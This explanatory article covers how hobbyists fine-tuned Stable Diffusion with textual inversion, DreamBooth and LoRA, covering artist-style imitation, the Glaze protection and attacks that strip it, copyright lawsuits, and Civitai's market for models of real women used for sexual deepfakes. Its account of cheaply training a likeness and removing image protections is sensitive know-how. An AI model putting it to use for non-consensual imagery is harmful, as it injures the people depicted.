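# DreamBooth, LoRA and textual inversion: how hobbyists trained faces and styles into open image models, 2022 to 2023

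## How do textual inversion, DreamBooth and LoRA teach an image model a new face or style?

DreamBooth, LoRA and textual inversion are methods for teaching an image generator a specific face, object or style from a few pictures. Researchers call this task personalization. In 2022 and 2023, hobbyists used all three to train Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that anyone could download.

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a neural network that removes noise from pictures. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, the network estimates that noise, and the program adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the error. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. A second network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into numbers. The denoising network takes in these numbers along with the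 noisy picture at every step, so the prompt guides the result.

In August 2022, the company Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights, which let people run the model on their own computers and change it. They could fine-tune this general base model, which no hobbyist could have afforded to build, by continuing its training on a few new pictures.

The base model could depict only people and styles that were common in its training data, about 2.3 billion captioned pictures from the web. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024), Verma, Rassin and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures for each of several hundred names to estimate how many training pictures were needed before the likeness jumped. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, the estimates were about 364 pictures for celebrities, 234 for politicians, 112 for classical art styles and 198 for modern ones. They come from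 comparing different people, because retraining the model with more or fewer pictures of one person would have cost millions of dollars. Most private people, and many working illustrators, presumably have too few pictures in the training data to reach these thresholds.

### Textual inversion: a new word for an unchanged model

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues at Tel Aviv University and the chip company NVIDIA introduced textual inversion in *An Image is Worth One Word* on 2 August 2022. Their method leaves the image model unchanged.

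A text encoder first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one, a list of numbers representing that token. The rest of the model works from these lists. For textual inversion, Gal and colleagues added a made-up word, written here as S, and searched for the embedding that would lead the model to reproduce the user's three to five pictures.

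Each training step takes one of the pictures, compresses it into a smaller grid of numbers z, and adds noise ε at a randomly chosen level t, which gives zₜ. The program pairs it with a bland caption such as "A photo of S". The denoising network then estimates the noise, and the program measures how far off the estimate is. Training looks for the embedding v that minimizes

E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c(v))‖²

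where ε̂ is the network's estimate, c(v) is the text encoder's output for a caption containing the new embedding, and E is the average over pictures, captions and draws of noise. The model's original training used the same loss. But original training adjusts the weights of the denoising network and the text encoder, whereas textual inversion holds both fixed and adjusts v alone. The search starts from the embedding of a rough description, such as "cat", and in the published experiments it ran for 5,000 steps. That took roughly two hours on two V100s, a type of data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

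To teach the model a style, users only have to change the caption to "A painting in the style of S". Gal and colleagues demonstrated this with pictures by the artists QinniArt and David Revoy.

Textual inversion does not change the model itself, so the model keeps all its existing abilities, but a new embedding can only produce what the model could already generate. Gal and colleagues acknowledged that the method could miss precise shapes and capture something more like the gist of an object. When they gave the subject two or three made-up words instead of one, the likeness stayed about the same and the results became harder to edit. They also found that, with a single word, an embedding far from those of ordinary words reproduced the subject better, but the pictures followed the rest of the prompt less well.

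"An Image is Worth One Word", the paper that introduced textual inversion, judged that the method did not yet preserve identity well enough for forged pictures of private people to be a concern. But it warned that users could train on an artist's pictures without consent instead of paying the artist for work. Both remarks concern a diffusion model with 1.4 billion parameters that predated Stable Diffusion. Others soon applied the method to Stable Diffusion.

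### DreamBooth: retraining the model around a rare word

Later that month, *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method from Google Research that instead retrained the model's own weights, again from three to five pictures. Google did not release the code, so outsiders wrote their own versions.

DreamBooth gives every training picture the same caption, such as "a [V] dog". [V] stands for a rare identifier, and "dog" is the class noun, which names the kind of thing the subject is.

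The identifier has to be close to meaningless. An ordinary word such as "special" already has associations, which training would first have to undo. A random string such as "xxy5syt00" is not much better, because the software may split it into single letters, which also have strong associations. Ruiz and colleagues therefore searched the text encoder's vocabulary for rare tokens of three characters or fewer. Hobbyists often settled on "sks". Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models, also uses it in the sample prompt "a photo of sks dog" in its guide *LoRA Support in Diffusers*.

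The class noun lets the model fill in what the training pictures leave out. Four photographs of a cat from the front don't show its back, but the base model has trained on many pictures of cats. To test how much the noun matters, Ruiz and colleagues trained Google's image model, Imagen, on five subjects with the right noun, a wrong noun or none. They scored the results with DINO, a vision network that turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. The average similarity between generated and real pictures was 0.744 with the correct noun, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. These gaps are wide, though five subjects is a small sample. When the researchers labelled a backpack a "can", it sometimes came out cylindrical.

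The noun also causes a problem that Ruiz and colleagues call language drift. Every caption contains the word "dog" and every picture shows the same dog, so the model gradually starts producing that dog whenever a prompt mentions any dog. In a related fault, the model keeps showing the subject in the poses of the original photographs.

Their remedy was to go on showing the model other dogs. Before fine-tuning starts, the untouched base model generates up to about 1,000 pictures from the prompt "a dog". Training then minimizes a sum of two errors, the second of which is the prior-preservation loss:

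E [ wₜ ‖x̂(xₜ, c) − x‖² + λ wₛ ‖x̂(pₛ, cₚ) − p‖² ]

Here x is one of the user's pictures, xₜ is the same picture with noise added, c is the encoded caption "a [V] dog", and x̂ is the model's estimate of the clean picture. In the second term, p is one of the generated dogs, pₛ is its noisy version, and cₚ is the encoded caption "a dog". The factors wₜ and wₛ weight the different noise levels, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Ruiz and colleagues used λ = 1. The first term trains the model to associate the rare word [V] with the user's dog, while the second helps preserve what the model already associates with "dog".

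In a test on 15 subjects with Imagen, the extra term cut the resemblance between supposedly random members of a class and the user's own subject from 0.664 to 0.493. Fidelity to the subject fell from 0.712 to 0.684, which seems a small loss. The whole procedure took about 1,000 steps, or five minutes for Stable Diffusion on one A100, a data-centre GPU that few hobbyists owned but many could rent.

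### Which of the two gives the better likeness?

Ruiz and colleagues compared DreamBooth with textual inversion on Stable Diffusion. DreamBooth scored 0.668 on DINO, a measure of image similarity, and textual inversion scored 0.569. Real photographs of the same subject scored 0.774 against one another. When the researchers asked 72 people which of two pictures better reproduced the subject, DreamBooth won 68% of the comparisons and textual inversion 22%, with the rest undecided. DreamBooth also won on matching the prompt, 81% to 12%.

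DreamBooth's inventors ran this comparison, and they used textual inversion with settings its creators had chosen for a different model. The comparison covered 30 objects and pets, including backpacks, stuffed animals and dogs. It did not test faces or artists' styles, the two uses that later caused most of the conflict.

In a later study of faces, also from Google, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2023) tested both methods against a faster one of their own, *HyperDreamBooth*. A face-recognition network gave DreamBooth 0.618 and textual inversion 0.623, practically a tie, but DreamBooth led on DINO by 0.441 to 0.289. Its advantage on faces therefore depends on the metric, and a hobbyist who cared only about a recognizable face may have gained less from retraining the whole model than the first comparison suggests.

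An outside team, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), got a result closer to the original one. In *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, their own method beat textual inversion and roughly matched DreamBooth on ten subjects, again objects, pets and scenes. They had first found that fine-tuning the entire model changes the cross-attention layers most. These layers combine the encoded prompt with the picture and hold only 5% of the model's weights. Most of the 3 GB file a DreamBooth user saved was therefore a copy of weights that had hardly changed, and by training just part of the cross-attention layers, the team cut the file to 75 MB.

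### LoRA: storing only the change

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, takes that saving much further. It was first developed for language models at Microsoft, where every fine-tuned copy of GPT-3 took up 350 GB. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze the original weights and trained a small addition to them.

A neural network's weights sit in large matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. For one such matrix W₀, LoRA computes

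W = W₀ + αBA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, and α is a number that sets the strength of the change. (Hu and colleagues divide α by the rank, a detail that makes it easier to compare settings.) The product BA has the same shape as W₀, so the two add up entry by entry. B starts out as all zeros, which means that training begins from exactly the base model.

A matrix with 640 rows and 640 columns holds 409,600 weights, and ordinary fine-tuning may change each one independently. In LoRA with a rank of 4, B has 640 rows and 4 columns, and A has 4 rows and 640 columns. Each holds 2,560 numbers, so training adjusts 5,120 in all, or 1.25% of the original count. The product BA can still change all 409,600 weights, but not independently, because every row of the change is a mixture of the same four rows of A.

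Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a large model to a narrow task needs few independent directions of change. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough for matrices whose full rank was 12,288. With a rank of 4, they shrank the saved file from 350 GB to 35 MB. Storing a hundred adapted versions would then take about 354 GB, including the base model, instead of 35 TB.

Simo Ryu, an independent researcher, brought LoRA to Stable Diffusion in late 2022. The earliest dated update in Ryu's project notes, as copied in the software index Ecosyste.ms under *lora*, is from 10 December, so the first release came no later than that. Ryu said the aim was to make fine-tuned models easier to share, because people wanted to try each other's models but the files were too large to download and use. Ryu's LoRA files were between 1 and 6 MB, and training ran about twice as fast as DreamBooth.

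Hugging Face added LoRA to Diffusers, its widely used library for diffusion models, at the end of January 2023. According to Synced's *Hugging Face Releases LoRA Scripts for Efficient Stable Diffusion Fine Tuning* (2023), the scripts produced a 3.29 MB file, about a thousandth of the size of the denoising network, and ran on a graphics card with 11 GB of memory. LoRA needs less memory because training software stores extra data for each weight it adjusts, and LoRA freezes the original weights. A gaming card such as the RTX 2080 Ti was now enough, and Hugging Face pointed users without one to free online services.

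DreamBooth and LoRA can be used together, though people often speak of them as rivals. DreamBooth is a recipe for what to train on that uses a rare word, a class noun and a supply of other pictures from the same class, while LoRA is a way of training and storing a change to the model, whatever the recipe. Ryu's software and the Hugging Face scripts let users follow the DreamBooth recipe while training only the LoRA matrices. Ryu also offered a way to combine LoRA with textual inversion, by first finding an embedding for the subject and then training the matrices around it.

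When hobbyists compared "LoRA" with "DreamBooth", they were usually comparing a small update with a full retraining. In *Introducing LoRA*, for example, Replicate, which sells model hosting, found LoRA better than DreamBooth at styles but worse at faces, which looked uncanny and not quite like the person. It presented this as an impression from its own experiments and gave no measurements. It recommended 5 to 10 pictures for a face or an object, and said 20 to 100 would give better results for a style.

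Captioning also changed over time. In *Navigating Text-to-Image Customization*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) noted that hobbyists had seen poor results from bare captions such as "A photo of [V]". The researchers used automatic tagging software to describe each training picture, then deleted the tags that belonged to the subject. The trigger word then stands for whatever the remaining tags do not describe.

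### Cost, file size and sharing

| Method | What training changes | Size of the saved file | Reported training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | One new embedding; the model stays as it was | One list of numbers, far below 1 MB | Roughly 2 hours on two V100s (Gal and colleagues) |
| DreamBooth | All the weights of the denoising network, sometimes the text encoder too | About 3 GB (Kumari and colleagues) | 5 minutes on an A100 (Ruiz and colleagues); about 20 minutes (Replicate) |
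| LoRA | Small added matrices, usually in the attention layers; the base model stays frozen | 1 to 6 MB (Ecosyste.ms); more at higher ranks | From 8 minutes (Replicate) |

The times come from different machines, models and numbers of steps, so they show only the order of magnitude. A long run on modest hardware can take much longer; Hugging Face's *LoRA*, a later guide, estimates about five hours for 15,000 steps on an 11 GB card. File sizes also varied. The blogger harrywang found that LoRA files on Civitai, a website for sharing such models, were often 100 or 200 MB because their makers had chosen a rank such as 128 instead of the default of 4. For the 640 by 640 matrix above, a rank of 128 means training 163,840 numbers, 40% as many as in the original matrix.

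Even the larger files were far smaller than a DreamBooth checkpoint, the file that holds a complete set of model weights. One hundred faces and styles would take up 300 GB as 3 GB checkpoints, but 329 MB as 3.29 MB LoRA files, plus one copy of the base model, which every user already had. A LoRA file of that size downloads in seconds and costs a website almost nothing to store.

The files were also easy to adjust and combine. A user could load a LoRA, change its strength through α, and remove it without damaging the base model. Ryu's tools could blend two of them, such as one for a character and one for an illustration style. Yeh and colleagues point out that a saved change can even work on a base model other than the one it was trained on, so a LoRA could remain useful when people moved to another variant of Stable Diffusion. By the time Yeh and colleagues wrote, a single website could receive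 thousands of new models in a week.

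## Could artists stop others from training models on their style?

Many of the models that hobbyists shared imitated living artists, who had little power to prevent it. Their options depended on how the copying worked. If the base model had learned an artist's style from its training data, a user only had to type the artist's name into a prompt. If it had not, the user could fine-tune it on the artist's pictures. The company behind the base model could make an artist's name less effective in prompts in its next version, but it could not control what people did with the weights they had already downloaded.

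### Copying by name: Greg Rutkowski

Greg Rutkowski is a Polish artist who paints fantasy scenes for games such as Dungeons & Dragons. In September 2022, within weeks of Stable Diffusion's release, the website Lexica listed about 93,000 prompts containing his name, as Heikkilä (2022) reported in *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it*. Picasso, Michelangelo and Leonardo da Vinci each appeared in about 2,000 prompts or fewer.

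Part of the reason was that Rutkowski had posted many high-quality pictures online with English descriptions, which help people who use screen readers and also served as ready-made captions for training. An earlier image generator, Disco Diffusion, had also offered his name as a sample prompt. When Rutkowski searched for himself online, he found pictures that carried his name but were not his, and he worried that his own work would soon be impossible to find. He did not blame the users, for whom it was "a cool experiment".

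Artists had no reliable way to get their pictures out of the training data. The painter Steve Henderson's wife, Carolyn, who manages his work, asked Stability AI to remove his pictures and got no answer. The company's technology chief, Tom Mason, referred artists to LAION, the German non-profit that had compiled the data. Even a successful request could affect only future models, because thousands of people already had the weights of existing ones.

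### Stable Diffusion 2.0

In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, and using Rutkowski's name in a prompt no longer produced his style. Many people assumed the company had removed his work. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, its founder, Emad Mostaque, said it had neither taken artists out of the data nor blocked their names. It had replaced OpenAI's text encoder, which was trained on unpublished data, with one from LAION. "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," Mostaque wrote.

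This is plausible, because the denoising network receives the prompt only as numbers from the text encoder. If a name was rare in the encoder's training data, those numbers carry little information about the artist's style, even when the artist's pictures are still in the image model's training data. Stability AI's reasons for switching encoders are less clear. Mostaque spoke of better control and transparency, and of perhaps letting artists opt out later. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, thought it reasonable to assume that the company also wanted to avoid lawsuits.

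The company did deliberately filter sexual images out of the training data. Mostaque argued that an open model should not be able to produce both children and sexual content, since users could combine the two, so one had to be removed. Some users called this censorship, and a group named Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without these limits. Mostaque answered that people could add sexual content through fine-tuning, and he gave the same advice to those who missed the artists' styles. He compared the model to a pizza base to which the community could add toppings.

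In 2023, a Civitai user called Lykon published a LoRA that restored Rutkowski's style, explaining that the artist's name had been one of the most popular in prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and was "mostly gone". Harrison Dupré reported in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System* that Lykon offered to take the file down if Rutkowski asked, but said an accurate, "immortal depiction" of the style was in everyone's interest. Taking it down would not have deleted copies already downloaded or stopped someone else from training another LoRA.

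### Copying by fine-tuning: Hollie Mengert

In autumn 2022, friends and fans told Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles, that a Reddit user had trained Stable Diffusion on 32 of her illustrations with DreamBooth and published the resulting model. Anyone could use it to approximate her style by typing "holliemengert artstyle". For *Invasive Diffusion*, Baio (2022) interviewed Mengert and the model's maker, Ogbogu Kalu, a Nigerian engineering student in Canada. Kalu said the training took about 2.5 hours on a rented GPU and cost less than $2.

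Mengert said she would have refused permission. She could not have given it for some of the pictures anyway, because clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House owned them. She also thought the model imitated her brush textures and colours but missed what mattered in her work, the expressions and characters that she believed got her hired. The use of her name bothered her most, because it tied her to pictures she had not made and might not like.

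Kalu did not know Mengert's work until he came across her illustrations while helping another Reddit user whose model had turned out badly. He wanted to make comics, which would have taken him years by hand. He believed that the training was legal, that courts would probably consider it fair use (the US exception that allows some copying without permission), and that nobody can copyright a style. He also thought the technology was inevitable. On Reddit he argued that everyone who used Stable Diffusion was contributing to "the destruction of the current industry", so fine-tuning it on one artist made no moral difference.

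Kalu had a point about the base model, which was also trained on artists' pictures without their permission. But his model singled out one working illustrator, Mengert, and used her name as its label. Kalu himself told Baio that the case was "rather different", because it used artists' own work to replace them. After hearing how Mengert felt, he renamed the model Illustration-Diffusion and added a note that she was not affiliated with it. He said he could no longer change the phrase that triggered the style. Two days later he released another model, trained on 40 pictures by the comic book artist James Daly III.

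### Glaze: changing the picture before posting it

Artists could still protect themselves by posting less, but most relied on the internet to find clients. In 2023, a team at the University of Chicago offered them a free program designed to make their pictures useless for fine-tuning. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes the program and a survey of 1,156 artists. Over 95% of the respondents posted their work online, and 53% of those had cut back or expected to. In that group, 55% thought doing so would significantly harm their careers.

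Glaze targets the feature extractor, the component that compresses each picture into numbers before training. Glaze changes the picture slightly so that these numbers look like those of a picture in another style. The artwork looks almost the same to a person, but a model that trains on it learns the wrong style.

Glaze first chooses the other style, called the target. It runs the artist's pictures through the feature extractor, averages the results, and compares this average with those of many other styles. If the target is too close to the artist's own style, copies will still resemble the artist's work, so Glaze picks at random from styles between the 50th and 75th percentile of distance. In the published tests, it had 1,119 candidates.

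Next, an image model repaints the artwork in the target style, for example as an oil painting by Van Gogh, while keeping the subject and layout. This version only serves as a guide, and the artist never posts it. Glaze then searches for a change δ to the original picture x that minimizes

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² + β · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

Here Φ is the feature extractor, T is the target style, and Ω(x, T) is the repainted picture. The first term measures the distance between the extracted features of the altered original and those of the repainted version. The second term limits visible damage. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to a person, p is the difference allowed, and β sets the penalty for exceeding it. The search took 1.2 minutes per picture on a good graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

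Glaze differs from earlier programs that altered photographs to defeat face recognition because it uses a repainted version of the artwork as a guide. Shan and colleagues tried two of the earlier programs on artworks, and both failed. Those programs changed objects and positions as well as style, which used up most of the change that a viewer would tolerate. Since the repainted picture shows the same scene as the original, Glaze can use nearly all of that change to alter style.

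### How well did Glaze work in its own tests?

Shan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on works by four current artists, who supplied unpublished pictures, and 195 historical artists. They showed volunteers from the survey a selection of the imitations, covering 13 artists, and asked whether the protection had succeeded. For the current artists, volunteers judged it successful in 94.3% of ratings when the copier had only Glazed pictures, compared with 4.6% when the pictures were unprotected. The figure was 87.2% when a quarter of an artist's pictures were Glazed, and it stayed above 85% when the copier tried several ways of removing Glaze's changes.

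Artists seemed willing to accept some loss of image quality. At p = 0.05, the setting used in the tests, more than 92% said they would post the altered picture on their own website. About a third would have accepted p = 0.2, at which anyone can see the changes.

These results come from people with a stake in the outcome. The team recruited its respondents through professional artists' networks and worked closely with Karla Ortiz, an illustrator who was suing image-model companies. The artists also counted an imitation as a failure if it was ugly, even when the style was recognizable. That standard makes sense if the aim is to protect commissions, but it produces a higher success rate than a strict test of style would.

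Shan and colleagues also acknowledged that a copier could still use pictures an artist had posted before Glaze existed, and that a future technique might defeat the protection. According to the Glaze website, the program does little for styles that base models can already imitate. It could have helped protect Mengert's new work, but people could imitate Rutkowski's style by typing his name into Stable Diffusion 1.5, without training on any new pictures. Artists had downloaded the program more than 740,000 times by June 2023.

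### The attacks on Glaze

The first published attack on Glaze, IMPRESS, appeared in late 2023. The Glaze team tested IMPRESS's code and reported several limitations in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). One was that the attack worked poorly for artists who were not famous enough to be in the base model's training data.

In June 2024, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) published a stronger challenge, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They tested Glaze and two similar programs, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they trained one model on the protected pictures and another on the unprotected originals. Paid online workers then compared the two models' images side by side for style and quality. If the protection had no effect, the workers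 would prefer the model trained on protected pictures about 50% of the time, and if it worked perfectly, almost never.

For Glaze, they preferred it 30% of the time even when the researchers used a common public training script and did not try to remove the protection. Glaze's own results had implied at most 10%. With the most effective of four simple removal methods, the median across artists rose to about 40%. Across all three programs, that method worked about as well on contemporary artists (43.5%) as on historical ones (42.2%), so the artist's fame no longer explained the result.

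The online workers were not artists. Hönig and colleagues had approached artists, but most did not want to join a study that might show the weaknesses of their protection. They argue that ordinary viewers matter too, because they are potential customers. That is fair, but an art director who hires illustrators may notice differences that an online worker misses. The study also covered only ten artists, and the results varied widely among them.

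In its reply, the Glaze team confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. It released version 2.1 with added resistance and argued that removing Glaze damages the artwork, especially faces and textured pictures, so the copier loses part of the style along with the protection. But after receiving the attackers' code, the team acknowledged that this code produced better pictures than the version the team had first tested.

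The two sides also disagreed about whether weak protection is worth having. Hönig and colleagues warned that artists who believed their work was safe might post pieces they would otherwise have kept offline. The Glaze team compared its program to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful although attackers sometimes get past them, and said that artists understood they would need to update it. But updating Glaze, unlike updating a virus scanner, cannot restore protection to pictures that copiers have already saved. Glaze can still help an artist who uses it to hinder casual copiers, but relying on it to post an entire portfolio is riskier.

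Later attacks made that risk greater. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) introduced software that learns to recognize and remove the changes made by several protection programs, including Glaze. It detected 99.98% of pictures altered by Nightshade, a different program that tries to corrupt models trained on a picture without permission, and raised no false alarms on clean pictures. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) points to the likely weakness in Glaze: its changes follow patterns that recur from one picture to the next, so software can learn them.

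Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* that general-purpose image models removed a range of protections, so a copier may not need special software. In a test on Mist, OpenAI's image model removed the protection better than LightShed, which largely failed. Murtuza Jadliwala, one of LightShed's creators, also worked on this study. The comparison used pictures of cats rather than artists' styles and did not include Glaze, so it is stronger evidence of how easy removal has become than of how safe any particular artist is.

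Artists also have no simple way to tell whether their own pictures are well protected. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) applied six protection methods, again not including Glaze, to 300 artworks. They counted an artwork as protected if about half of the imitations lost its style or were too distorted to use. With a single method and strength, and a limit on visible change, about 18% of the artworks were not protected, including nearly half of the quarter that were hardest to protect. Choosing the method and strength separately for each picture cut the overall failure rate to below 5%. But if the copier used a strong removal technique, no method or strength worked for many of the artworks, and the researchers' software could only warn the artist before posting.

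### What copyright law protects

Kalu was right that copyright generally does not cover a style. It protects particular pictures, but anyone may paint a new one in a living artist's style. In 2024, the US Copyright Office considered complaints about AI imitations but declined to recommend a new right in artistic style. Artists and image owners have therefore sued developers for copying their pictures to train models.

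The cartoonist Sarah Andersen complained in *The Alt-Right Manipulated My Comic. Then A.I. Claimed It* (2022) that image generators had reduced "my life's work to an algorithm". Two weeks later, in January 2023, Andersen, Ortiz and the painter Kelly McKernan sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt in federal court in San Francisco. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the claims that October, but in August 2024 he allowed the main copyright claims in an amended complaint to proceed, including the claim that Stability AI encouraged others to infringe by distributing Stable Diffusion. He decided only that the artists' allegations, if true, could amount to infringement, and left open whether training is fair use.

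One disputed question in *Andersen v. Stability AI* is whether the model itself contains copies of the training images. Kalu had told Baio that it could not, because the model was trained on more than 100 terabytes of images but its file is only about 4 GB. The artists used a similar comparison to argue that it does, quoting Mostaque's claim that Stable Diffusion had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a small file that could recreate them. Orrick found their theory plausible enough to go forward.

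A British court has rejected a similar theory. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London in 2023, but dropped its claim about training during the trial in June 2025 because it could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. Getty still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. In November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled that it was not, because the weights do not store the pictures. Getty won only on a narrow trademark point, because some early versions had produced pictures with its watermarks. In December, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright question. Getty has also sued in the United States, where it moved its case from Delaware to California in August 2025.

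Both lawsuits concern companies that trained base models on enormous collections of images, and neither settles whether a hobbyist can download 32 illustrations and train on them. The hobbyist also makes copies, so an artist might have a claim, but only over pictures whose copyright the artist owns. In Mengert's case, some of the claims would have belonged to Disney and Penguin Random House. A lawsuit would also have cost her far more than the $2 Kalu spent on the model.

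## How did model sharing feed sexual deepfakes, and what did the hosting sites do?

A LoRA can reproduce a person's face as easily as an illustrator's style, and hobbyists shared both kinds on the same websites. The best known, Civitai, opened in November 2022, three months after Stable Diffusion's release. Many of its models depicted real women, and people used some of them to make sexual deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic sexual pictures or videos of identifiable people. Researchers call these non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) when the person depicted has not agreed to them.

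Sexual deepfakes are older than Stable Diffusion. A 2019 survey by the company Deeptrace, cited in Wagner and Cetinic's *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), found that 96% of deepfakes online were pornographic. Civitai later provided a public collection of ready-made models of particular people.

### What people shared on Civitai

Civitai's users upload checkpoints, LoRAs and embeddings for others to download, and post pictures made with them. The site also runs its own image generator, which users pay for in a virtual currency called Buzz. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer report in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) that Civitai had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month in November 2024. It had raised more than $5 million from investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

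Much of the material did not depict real people. Wagner and Cetinic collected the records of 231,252 models and 40.6 million pictures that users had posted by the end of 2024. About 30% of the models were tagged "anime", and many drew characters from series such as One Piece and Dragon Ball. Others imitated art styles, as the Rutkowski LoRA did.

The pictures became more sexual over time. Civitai rated 41% of newly posted pictures above PG, its mildest category, in January 2023, and 80% by December 2024. These figures overstate the amount of pornography because they include PG-13 pictures, which may show only revealing clothes or some violence. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the claim by Civitai's founder, Justin Maier, in 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* that less than 20% of the site's content was "PG-13 or above".

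A model of a person can do more harm than a single picture because, as Wagner and Cetinic point out, anyone who downloads it can make as many new pictures of that person as they like. When people run the model on their own computers, the hosting site cannot see the prompts or the results.

A LoRA trained only on ordinary photographs can still be used to make sexual images of a person, because it often works on several variants of the same base model, including checkpoints that readily produce nudity. Such checkpoints were common. When Wagner and Cetinic gave Civitai's ten most downloaded checkpoints the one-word prompt "woman", most of the women in the resulting images were nude, while the prompt "man" often produced men in professional clothes. Some of the ten specialized in sexual images, so the result reflects what people were downloading rather than how image models behave in general.

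### How many models depicted real people?

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute tried to count these models. They first checked that Civitai models tagged "Celebrity" were almost always meant to produce photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person, then used the site's public data interface to collect the record of every model with that tag. By December 2024 there were 34,439, downloaded a total of 14.9 million times, or about 430 times each on average. About 80% were also tagged "LoRA". According to many of the descriptions, as few as 20 pictures had been enough for training.

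Some of the people depicted were not famous. More than 1,000 of the models had tags linking the person to Instagram, and one was of someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

A fairly small group made most of the models. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had uploaded only one, while a single user had uploaded 975. Money does not seem to have been the main reason, at least on the site itself, since tips for all these models totaled almost 1.5 million Buzz, or roughly $1,500.

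Hawkins and colleagues then read through a second sample by hand, checking the names and descriptions of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models on Civitai and Hugging Face. Flux is an open-weights image model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. About 2,080 of the models in the sample depicted identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women, judging by their names. The researchers found no sign that any of them had consented.

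The study provides less evidence about how many of the models people used for sexual pictures. Among the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy", but only 0.2% had "nude" and 0.1% "nsfw" (not safe for work). Because Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people, uploaders had good reason to avoid the more explicit tags. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not test what the models produced. They also could not count models that people kept to themselves or traded privately, and someone who trains a model on a former partner has little reason to publish it under the tag "Celebrity".

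The total also includes later uploads, so only part of the 34,439 can date from 2022 and 2023. The first "Celebrity" model appeared in the month Civitai opened, but uploads jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out. They reached almost 2,400 in December 2024, compared with an average of about 1,300 a month over the whole period.

Wagner and Cetinic got a similar total using a different label. Civitai marked 33,804 LoRAs and other add-ons, about 15% of all add-ons on the site, as depicting a "person of interest". After converting disguised spellings back to ordinary names and merging models of the same person, the researchers counted 16,078 people. Actors were the largest group, and adult performers were the second largest among women, based on professions guessed by a language model. The similar totals are reassuring, but both depend on labels from the same website.

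### Paying someone else to make the model

People who could not train a model themselves could pay for one. In autumn 2023, Civitai introduced "bounties", public requests with a reward in Buzz for the best entry. According to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*, many of the early bounties were for models of celebrities and influencers, nearly all women. At least one was for a private person with no significant online presence, whose face no base model would have been able to reproduce without further training.

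Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. About 61% were for LoRAs, so most requesters wanted a reusable tool rather than a finished picture. They classed 43% of the bounties as not safe for work because at least one sample image was rated R, X or XXX. When they also counted requests whose text mentioned adult content, the share rose to 48%. By September 2024, such requests made up more than half of each week's bounties.

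The team used a language model to pick out possible deepfake requests, and a person then checked each one. They confirmed 323, or about 7% of all bounties. Of these, 290 asked for deepfakes of women, 32 of men and one of a non-binary person. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual.

That number is probably too low. The language model would not process the most explicit sample images, so it judged bounties with adult ratings by title and description alone. It would have missed a request that identified the person only in a picture. The mild ratings of the other 299 are also weak evidence of what the requesters planned, since a LoRA delivered with harmless samples can still produce sexual pictures later.

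Civitai displayed a notice on many of these pages, permitting only work-safe, non-commercial images and explaining how the person depicted could ask for the bounty's removal. The notice appeared on 86% of the milder deepfake requests but only 58% of the sexual ones, where 10 of the 24 lacked it. The numbers are small, but Civitai's rules already prohibited these requests, so a warning would not have been enough.

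In four cases, the requester said they were the person or the person's spouse. One said so only after other users questioned the request. People considering the job could not check whether this was true, and a spouse who had not agreed had no independent way to confirm or deny it.

### The gap in Civitai's rules

Civitai's policy on real people prohibited "portraying people in any mature or suggestive context", and people could ask the site to remove models of themselves. But Hawkins and colleagues noted that the policy applied mainly to the pictures on the site. An uploader could publish a model of an actress with fully clothed samples, and anyone who downloaded it could use it to make sexual images. One uploader wrote that a model of an adult performer had been trained on sexual pictures and tended to produce them.

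The removal procedure relied on the person depicted to learn that the model existed, find it and ask for its removal. By then, others might have downloaded it hundreds of times.

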